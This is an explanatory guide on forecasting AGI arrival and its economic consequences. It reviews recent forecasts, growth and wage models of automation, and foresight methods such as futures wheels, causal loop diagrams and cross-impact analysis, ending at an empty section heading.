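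METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

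Suppose that in October 2025 someone thought AGI was six years away at the old rate of progress (an invented figure). If progress has since run twice as fast and stays at that rate, AGI arrives after three years, in late 2028. At 1.3 times the old rate it arrives in mid-2030, and at three times the old rate it arrives in late 2027. Further acceleration would bring these dates forward, and obstacles that don't yet show up in benchmarks would push them back.

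Few forecasters had expected so much acceleration so soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, three times the normal rate. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. METR's central estimate is still below a threefold acceleration and concerns only one company, so it does not settle whether AI progress will reach that rate.

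Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent. All of them now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

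Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which mostly put the arrival of the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The earliest median, February 2027, came from taking the August model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by as much as METR's report implied. This is a sensible update if the model is sound, but those futures were rare in it, and its failure to predict the acceleration is a reason to doubt its later predictions. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The agreement between methods is also less reassuring because several of them use METR's estimate or reports from Anthropic's staff, and the same small group chose many of the inputs.

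Others also revised their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. These forecasts are largely reactions to the same report, so combining them as if they were independent would be a mistake.

### How recent AI forecasts have fared

The best test so far involves the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions each with a million-dollar prize. In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. The median forecast was 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30 percent or less and a quarter gave 81 percent or more.

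In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The wording covers substantial AI assistance as well as a complete solution, so the proof counts regardless of how much mathematicians helped. On the 2040 question, an expert who answered 81 percent gets a Brier score of 0.04, and one who answered 30 percent gets 0.49. The median forecast for 2027 gets 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

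One event is weak evidence of bad calibration, but this miss is part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem of this kind. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

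Forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers, were also too low. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a model had beaten the median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2025 began. Todd later predicted a top score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but the top score had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

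According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

These misses are not independent. Faster progress than expected raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so ten underestimates may reflect one mistake. Todd says many of his early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Forecasters have since taken that trend into account, so moving today's forecasts earlier to correct for the old error may correct for it twice. The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that give rapid progress a low probability, but it is a poor guide to how long the last steps to AGI will take.

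### Using a distribution instead of a date

A forecaster predicting AGI's effects should use a probability for each period in which AGI might arrive. Many published forecasts are conditional, so the forecaster first has to adjust them for the chance that the condition fails, as in the office-work chain. Suppose that AI able to do all white-collar work has a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows development, and a 10 percent chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 40 percent, the overall probability is 34 percent. The 50 percent is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and the other figures are invented.

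The distribution also needs a long tail. The AI Futures Project points out that computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, so if AGI doesn't come soon, the remaining probability spreads over many years. The distribution should also include some probability that AGI won't arrive by 2125.

The next table uses such a distribution to estimate the probability of one effect, that a particular city converts half of its present office space to other uses by 2040. All the figures are invented.

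| AGI arrives | Probability | Chance of the effect by 2040 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 45% | 50% | 22.5% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 15% | 3.8% |
| 2041–2125 | 22% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Not by 2125 | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 28% |

The median arrival date falls in the 2030s. A forecaster who used only that date would give the effect the second row's 15 percent chance, about half the correct figure. Most of the effect's probability comes from early arrival, which leaves the city enough time to respond.

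The table is also easy to update. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster removes the first row and divides the other rows' contributions by their combined probability of 55 percent, which lowers the chance of the effect to about 10 percent. If AGI arrives before then, the chance rises to 50 percent. With only a median date, the forecaster would have to make a new estimate from scratch in either case.

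The exact date of AGI's arrival usually matters less for effects in 2125 than for earlier ones. Whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045, people will have had at least eighty years to respond to it by then. The date still matters if the first few years settle something lasting, such as who controls AGI, because different governments and companies may be in a position to decide in 2045 than in 2028.

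## Estimating the effects on growth, jobs and wages

Economists get from an arrival date to an economic forecast by assuming that AI has reached some level of ability and then estimating the effects on output, employment and pay. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters about these two steps separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

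### What economists expect

A survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it.

Participants read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which comes close to AGI. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people, but participants could assume that laws or habits would delay its use. On average, the economists gave the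 slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

The table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States.

| Measure | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
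| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

In the rapid scenario, superforecasters expected growth of 4.0 percent and AI specialists expected 5.3 percent. The experts taken together expected about 4 percent, which is as fast as the United States grew between 1951 and 1973. Only part of the expected fall in labour force participation is due to AI. Economists expected participation to drop to 59.2 percent even if AI progress was slow, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.2 percentage points, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, to AI.

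Workers' total pay can rise even if their share of output falls. By 2050 the economy would be 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast. Workers would get 45 percent of output instead of 50 percent, so their total pay would be about 13 percent higher. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

The forecasts also range widely around the medians. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario and got a 10 percent chance that growth around 2050 would exceed 8.4 percent and about a 14 percent chance that participation would fall below 45 percent.

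### What the forecasters disagree about

Karger and colleagues also divided the spread in the forecasts into four parts. The spread is how much the outcome would vary if one picked a scenario at random, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's range. Two parts come from economists' uncertainty and disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario, and the other two come from their uncertainty and disagreement about which scenario will occur.

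| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the effects of capable AI therefore contributes far more to the spread in growth forecasts than disagreement about whether it arrives. The economists did disagree about its arrival, as a quarter of them put the chance of slow progress at 17 percent or less and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more. But this made little difference to their growth forecasts because they expected fairly similar growth in every scenario.

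Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent. Their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.26 percentage points if both think rapid progress would add 1.3 points to growth, but by 3 points if both think it would add 15. People who expect AGI to transform growth could easily disagree mainly about when it will arrive.

Participants may also have interpreted the scenarios differently. The scenarios combined software and robots, and an economist who imagined clumsy robots would expect smaller effects than one who imagined capable ones. In the decomposition, that difference appears as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small, since most participants who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software than in robotics.

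In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham finds the growth forecasts hard to believe. In the rapid scenario, machines outdo people at most tasks by 2030 and progress continues for another twenty years, yet the economists expect growth to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than with slow progress. Whether that is reasonable depends on which model of growth is right.

### When machines replace labour

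The most cautious estimates come from multiplying the share of work AI will take over by the saving in cost. If AI profitably takes over 5 percent of all work within ten years and makes it 15 percent cheaper (invented figures), productivity rises by 0.75 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 points a year. Daron Acemoglu used this method and, according to Karger and colleagues, estimated a near-term gain of about 0.07 points a year. With different assumptions about how much work AI could profitably do, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 0.5 to 1.3 points. The method counts only the savings from doing today's work more cheaply, so it leaves out any acceleration in growth from machines building more machines or doing research.

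Growth models can. In the standard one, output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* (machines and buildings) and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent because each machine has fewer people to work with it. If machines can do everything people do, they no longer need people to work with them. Once they far outnumber workers, the model becomes

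*Y* = *A* × *K*

and doubling capital doubles output. If people invest a share *s* of output and a fraction *δ* of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate is *s* × *A* − *δ*.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. In the paper's simulations, growth after AGI settles at 18 percent a year. Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, and capital depreciates by 10 percent a year. People respond to high returns by saving 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18. Full automation makes this fast growth possible, but it also requires people to keep reinvesting much of what is produced. If they saved only 20 percent, which is closer to what rich countries invest now, the same formula would give zero growth.

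Growth can also accelerate if machines do the research. Suppose technology improves at the rate

growth of *A* = *c* × *R* / *A*^*β*

where *R* is the resources that go into research, *c* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When research depends on people, *R* grows slowly and harder ideas hold progress back. When machines do it, *R* can be a fixed share of output. Ignoring wear, the growth rate of *A* then tends towards (*s*/*β*) × *A*. Each doubling of technology doubles the rate of improvement, so the next doubling takes half as long, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. A higher *β* delays this date but does not prevent it.

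Economists call this explosive growth. Infinite output is impossible, so the model must stop applying at some point before that date. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that physical capital will become the next bottleneck once human thinking is no longer essential. Cunningham expects land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually.

### When slow tasks hold back the rest

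The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US growth stayed near 2 percent over that period. Jones attributes this to weak links in production, which are tasks that people still do slowly and that nobody can skip.

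Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much weak links matter. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *q* of GDP, and everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *q*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

The elasticity of substitution *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. When *σ* is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 − *q*). The table gives output as a multiple of today's.

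| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3. At that value, perfectly automating a third of the economy adds less than a decade of 2 percent growth would. But the result is extremely sensitive to *σ*, especially when little work is left for people.

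They also simulate the future with a model in which AI helps to produce both goods and ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Their estimates of past automation are uncertain because they come from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. In their main estimate for private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the difference falls to 0.1 points.

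Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the dispute over growth largely to weak links. Yet full automation leads to explosive growth in both kinds of model, including Jones and Tonetti's. The question is whether any essential tasks will remain for people, and for how long. Cunningham, who defines AGI as AI that can do every human task, including physical ones through a robot, argues that a world where such tasks remain does not have AGI yet. But AI that does most economically valuable work could still leave many essential tasks to people.

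Checking AI's work may be the last weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the essential 1 percent of human oversight would prevent explosive growth. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

### Why wages could rise and then fall

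Automation has two opposing effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. But it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, where they compete with each other. Investment in machines helps workers because it increases the output of automated tasks and makes human work relatively scarce. Korinek and Suh describe this process as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

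With their value of *σ* (0.5), and with *f* as the share of tasks that machines can do, output before labour loses its scarcity is

*Y* = *A* / (*f*²/*K* + (1 − *f*)²/*L*)

The wage is what one more worker would add to output. Korinek and Suh start with 61 percent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker. The next table uses their equations and starting values to show how the wage changes, with the starting wage set at 100.

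| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

With twice the capital, wages rise at first and then collapse before full automation. Once the automated share exceeds *K* / (*K* + *L*), there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, so some must compete directly with machines. At the starting level of capital, this happens when machines can do 82 percent of tasks.

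Korinek and Suh's three main scenarios differ in how fast machines automate tasks. In business as usual, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Investment keeps pace with automation, and output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years, and wages rise slightly before collapsing. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, gave each of the three scenarios more than a 10 percent chance.

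Wages can recover after a collapse. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages begin to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up with automation. Wages can also hold up if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest. If AI improves technology as well as replacing workers, even the wage after full automation rises over time. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, then even in the business-as-usual scenario wages eventually fall to what a machine earns.

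These results concern wages, but households can have other income. A worker who owned enough shares in the machines would be better off after wages collapsed than before. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected median household income to rise even if AI progress was rapid, but they were considering less complete automation.

### Tools and autonomous agents

The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extreme cases. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World, AI systems can replace both, and companies can create more of these systems by buying computing power. Sytsma ran both versions of a growth model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, with different assumptions each time.

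| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No further effect from AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme runs pull that average up. Compounding the median growth rates for 20 years gives a ratio of about 1.7, which is a better guide to a typical run.

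The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many AI workers a given amount of computing power will support. Sytsma's highest value for this number is a thousand times the lowest. In about 2 percent of the runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World because its agents are scarce and inefficient. Growth also depends on the share of researchers that are AI agents. Agent World gains a large advantage when that share is above 90 percent, but only marginal improvements when it is 10 to 50 percent.

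Sytsma assumes that AI is safe and that the economy adjusts without friction, so Agent World is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. Even under these assumptions, Tool World would be better if its advantages in safety or stability were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk.

### How fast capable AI would spread

The economists in the Chicago Fed survey most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They expected AI to assist with 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. Even if progress was rapid, they expected only 24 percent.

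The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Better methods can appear within months, but adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws change. In work such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, an organisation needs evidence that a system is reliable before depending on it. Some of that evidence comes only from experience in real workplaces, which developers cannot replace with more computing power.

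Cunningham replies that the effects of AGI would be visible even if adoption were very slow. He supposes that there are 100 million AI workers equivalent to humans in 2030 and that their number doubles every year. Once capital catches up, the economy's potential output also roughly doubles every year, and after five years it is 32 times the starting level. If firms took 20 years to close half of the gap between actual and potential output, they would close about 3.5 percent of it a year, which by then would be more than the original GDP.

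The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on adoption speeding up in proportion to the gap. A larger gap does not speed up adoption much if the limit is how many hospitals managers can reorganise or power stations engineers can build in a year. Cunningham also starts from AI that can already do any job, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build such AI without the slow learning they describe.

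Autonomous agents might spread faster than electric motors did, because a firm could give an agent the same software and instructions as a new employee without rebuilding its premises. The firm would still have to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, so adoption is likely to be fastest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. A forecaster should therefore estimate adoption separately for each industry.

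### What the US figures show so far

In early 2026, AI's effect on the whole US economy was still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations, according to Karger and colleagues. Growth averaged 2.4 percent a year over the five years to 2025. For the five years to 2030, the economists expected 2.0 percent if AI progress was slow and 3.3 percent if it was rapid. Because these are five-year averages, one fast quarter would be only weak evidence of faster growth. If growth averaged 2.4 percent in 19 quarters and reached a hypothetical annual rate of 5 percent in the other, the five-year average would rise only to 2.5 percent. AI can also raise growth before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

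Productivity is more informative because it measures output per hour of work. In 2025 it was growing by 1.9 percent a year. The economists expected 2.0 percent by 2030 if AI progress was slow and 3.2 percent if it was rapid. Several years of growth at the higher rate would be good evidence that AI was having a large effect, though other causes could also produce such growth.

Workers' share of output was 55.5 percent in 2025. The economists expected it to fall to 55 percent by 2030 if progress was slow and to 52 percent if progress was rapid. A falling share is consistent with the models of automation, but high profits for other reasons would also lower it.

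The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a US study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found similar declines among young workers, but these were not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.

### Which models remain usable after 2050

The Chicago Fed survey ends in 2050 and Sytsma's simulations in 2045. Extending their growth rates to 2125 would assume that the economy keeps the same structure for another 75 years. Acemoglu's method becomes unreliable even sooner, because it starts from today's tasks and costs.

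The models of Jones and Tonetti and of Korinek and Suh are still useful for conditional forecasts. If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5 percent a year. If no such tasks remain, growth accelerates until something else becomes scarce. Forecasters may not be able to tell from early data which path the economy is on. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on historical automation, the paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

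If energy use kept pace with an economy that began growing at 18 percent a year in 2045, then around 2100 it would reach the limit set by sunlight. For the last decades before 2125, a forecaster who expects full automation should focus more on who owns the scarce resources than on the growth rate.

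## Mapping second- and third-order effects

Economists can use growth models to estimate how far wages might fall, but these models leave out most of what displaced office workers, landlords and tax authorities would do next. To find such responses, analysts work through a list of effects and ask what would follow from each one.

### Identify, analyse, evaluate

One of these procedures is technology assessment, which Porter divides into ten steps. Assessors agree on the scope with the people who will use the study, describe the technology and the society around it, and forecast how both will change. Then come three steps that Porter calls "the soul of TA":

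1. Identify impacts: what might result?
2. Analyse them: how much is likely?
3. Evaluate them: so what?

The assessors finish by comparing policies and reporting to everyone concerned. They should repeat the steps, because a policy considered near the end may have effects that belong on the first list.

Porter widens that list with a checklist: technology, health, institutional, social, political, economic, cultural, individual, environmental and security. In the office-work example, most people would think of jobs and pay without it. "Health" might prompt them to ask how losing daily contact with colleagues affects people, and "security" might prompt them to ask what happens if most of a country's firms depend on the same few data centres.

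Andrews suggests three sources of ideas: historical analogies, close study of how people work, and projections from models. In one of his examples, a hospital brought in a computerised system for doctors' orders to reduce medical errors, but patient mortality rose because the system did not perform as expected in real conditions. Someone who had studied how the staff worked might have foreseen the problem.

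### The futures wheel

Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971, while he was a graduate student in education. He explains the method in *The Futures Wheel* (2021). A group writes an event in the middle of a page, asks what would follow from it, and writes the answers in a ring around it. The leader then tells the group to forget the original event and ask what each effect in the ring would lead to. Those answers form a second ring, and so on. Foresight teams still use the method. The United Nations Development Programme's *Introduction to the Futures Wheel* has teams start with outcomes they have already ranked as priorities.

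The table shows part of a wheel with "AI does most remote office work" in the middle. This central change is already a first-order effect of using AGI, so the first ring contains second-order effects and the second ring contains third-order effects.

| First ring | Second ring |
|---|---|
| Employers hire fewer office workers | Former office workers apply for hands-on jobs, so pay in those jobs falls |
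| | Governments collect less tax on wages, so they tax the use of AI |
| | Few beginners learn office work, so eventually few people can check what AI does |
| Legal, design and accounting work becomes much cheaper | Builders and clinics start projects they could not afford before, so pay in hands-on jobs rises |
| | People file more lawsuits and appeals, so courts fall behind |
| Firms give up office space | Landlords turn offices into flats, so city-centre rents fall |
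| | Cafés and shops that served office workers close |
| Firms buy far more computing power | Data centres use more electricity, so its price rises |
| | Energy companies expect years of high demand and build power stations, so the price later falls |

There are two pairs of opposing effects. Pay in hands-on jobs falls as more people apply for them and rises as employers start more projects. The price of electricity rises with demand and falls with new supply. Glenn similarly found both "more control" and "less control" in the second ring of a wheel for the US National Security Agency. He argues that such contradictions can be useful because they identify a critical issue. The group then has to estimate the size and timing of each effect. If a data centre takes two years to build and a power station eight (invented figures), electricity prices will probably rise for several years before they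 fall.

The wheel also contains a loop, because a second-ring effect slows the change in the middle. If governments tax the use of AI, AI costs more, and firms leave some office work to people.

### Choosing which effects to keep

If every effect leads to four more, the three rings contain 4, 16 and 64 effects, or 84 in all, and each is a separate claim about the future. Suppose each effect has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before it and no other cause. The group should then expect 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 of the 84 claims to come true, and it has to decide which ones deserve more work.

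Glenn reports that some groups use a "rule of unanimity", under which they enter an effect only if everyone finds it plausible. The rule keeps out wild speculation but also discards good ideas. If each of five people independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting a sound idea, all five will accept it only 33 percent of the time. *The Futures Polygon* describes a variant of the wheel whose inventors thought the original lacked a way to estimate how likely each effect was.

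*Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction* (Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich, 2025) reviews 40 methods for foreseeing the side effects of technology and recommends using preset categories to find effects, then rating them for plausibility, probability and severity. Forecasters should also consider reversibility, because people can often wait for a reversible effect to appear and then correct it, but they have to anticipate an irreversible one. The next table applies all this to four effects from the wheel, with invented scores.

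| Effect | Probability | Importance (1–5) | Probability × importance | Can people undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafés and shops close | 70% | 1 | 0.7 | Easily | Drop |
| Landlords turn offices into flats | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | At some cost | Keep |
| Governments tax the use of AI | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | Yes, by repealing the tax | Keep |
| Few people can check AI's work | 15% | 5 | 0.75 | Not for decades | Keep |

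The rule here is to keep every effect that scores at least 1, along with any lower-scoring effect that is very important and hard to undo. The probability should cover every route to the effect, including those the group did not draw. Importance depends on whose interests count; for example, a landlord and a tenant will score a fall in rents differently.

Before dropping an effect that seems unimportant, the group should check what it leads to. Refrigerant leaks can seem unimportant by themselves, but they damaged the ozone layer. An effect like this can stay on the wheel as a link to an important one.

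### Causal loop diagrams

A futures wheel spreads outwards, so feedback loops are easy to overlook. Causal loop diagrams show them directly. The diagrams came into use in the 1970s and grew out of system dynamics, a way of simulating feedback that the engineer Jay Forrester developed.

Everything in the diagram has to be able to go up or down. "Technology" does not qualify, but "AI's share of office work" does. An arrow between two items gets a plus sign if an increase in the first raises the second, and a minus sign if it lowers the second. The tax loop looks like this:

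AI's share of office work →(−) wage-tax revenue →(−) tax on AI →(+) cost of using AI →(−) AI's share of office work

To see what a loop does, count its minus signs. An odd number makes it a balancing loop, which counteracts a change. An even number, including zero, makes it a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change. The tax loop has three minus signs, so it is balancing. This one is reinforcing:

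AI's share of office work →(+) AI companies' revenue →(+) spending on research →(+) quality of AI →(+) AI's share of office work

The signs do not show which loop is stronger. As an invented example, suppose that cheaper computing would raise AI's share of office work by 10 percentage points if nobody responded, and that the tax loop eventually takes away 0.4 points for each point of increase. With the tax loop alone, the final increase *x* satisfies *x* = 10 − 0.4*x*, so it is about 7 points. If only the reinforcing loop operated and added 0.4 points for each point, *x* = 10 + 0.4*x*, and the increase would be about 17 points. If both operated, they would cancel, leaving 10. A reinforcing loop that added a full point or more for each point would keep the share growing until something outside the loop stopped it.

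The timing of effects also matters. Firms might stop employing people for office work within two years, while a new tax takes ten years to come into force. By then many of the former employees will have found other work or retired, and the tax may not bring their jobs back.

Large diagrams can be hard to use. In 2007 the British government published a well-known map of the causes of obesity, which some people still cite as a diagram so crowded that it makes the problem seem hopeless. A group can avoid this by first agreeing on one or two central loops and about twenty items, and adding more only if it needs them.

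### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to examine how possible events would affect each other's probabilities. They first used it in a game called *Future*, which an aluminium company gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described an event, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to find out whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much it raised or lowered the chances of other events. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely.

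Outside the game, a forecaster begins by estimating the probability of each event and how that probability would change if each of the others happened. These estimates can contradict each other. In the office-work chain, A (AI does most remote office work by 2040) had a probability of 0.6, and B (employees' pay falls below 40 percent of national income by 2050) had a probability of 0.5 if A happened. Therefore

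P(B) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × P(B if not A) = 0.3 + 0.4 × P(B if not A)

The last probability must lie between 0 and 1, so P(B) must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The earlier figure of 0.34 is within this range. A forecaster who put P(B) at 0.2 would have to raise it to at least 0.3, lower P(B if A) to at most 0.33, or lower P(A) to at most 0.4. In *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), Gordon says that what people learn from making such corrections is one of the method's major benefits.

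The test catches only gross errors, as Gordon's example shows. He gives a 25 percent chance that chemists will do much of their research on computers and a 20 percent chance that chemical companies will get declining returns from conventional research. If computers take over, the chance of declining returns drops to 5 percent. If returns decline, the chance that computers take over rises to 50 percent. Both conditional estimates pass the test, but they imply different probabilities that both events happen. The first implies 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25 percent, and the second implies 0.20 × 0.50 = 10 percent.

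The estimates make more sense as claims about causes. Poor returns could push companies towards computers, and computers could then prevent poor returns. But the test applies to ordinary conditional probabilities, which describe how often events occur together, whatever the cause. Forecasters filling in a matrix need to agree on whether they are estimating causal effects or conditional probabilities.

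#### Simulating the matrix

Once the estimates are ready, a computer program simulates many possible futures:

1. Pick an event and draw a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its probability.
2. Adjust the odds of the remaining events, where odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). If A would raise an event's odds from 0.5 to 1, for example, multiply them by 2 when A happens. Use a different multiplier when it does not.
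3. Repeat until every event has an outcome. This completes one play.
4. Run thousands of plays. An event's new probability is the share of plays in which it happens.

We can add a third event, T, to A and B. T is a heavy tax on AI by 2060, with a probability of 30 percent overall, 40 percent if A happens and 50 percent if B happens (invented figures). In one play, the first random number is 0.42, so A happens. That raises the probability of B to 50 percent and of T to 40 percent. The next number is 0.71, so B does not happen, and the probability of T drops to 28 percent. The last is 0.15, so T happens. In this future, AI does most remote office work and employees' share of income holds up, but the government still taxes AI heavily.

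If the program always takes the events in this order, T happens in 31 percent of plays, close to the original 30 percent. But T happens in 44 percent of the plays that include A, compared with the forecaster's estimate of 40 percent. That estimate already included A's effect on pay, and the program counts this effect again when it adjusts T for B.

Another problem is that Gordon's program picks events in random order, which weakens their influence on one another. In his example, more government intervention in innovation should raise the chance of declining research returns from 20 to 40 percent. But when he makes the intervention certain and reruns the matrix, the chance rises only to 29 percent. The other results also show roughly half of the stated influence, probably because in half of the plays the program settles the affected event before the cause. Taking the events in date order avoids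 this.

#### How many judgements it takes

A matrix of *n* events needs *n*² − *n* conditional judgements, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon warns that with forty events the "chances for falling asleep before completion are high". A matrix of all 84 effects on the full wheel would need 6,972 judgements, so it makes sense to prune the wheel to about ten effects first. Putting those effects in date order halves the number of judgements to 45, because later events cannot affect earlier ones.

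Even a full matrix covers only pairs of events, so it can't represent a government that might tax AI only if pay falls and voters also blame AI for the fall. Gordon also concedes that nobody has proved people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than the probabilities of the events themselves.

### Do these methods find more effects?

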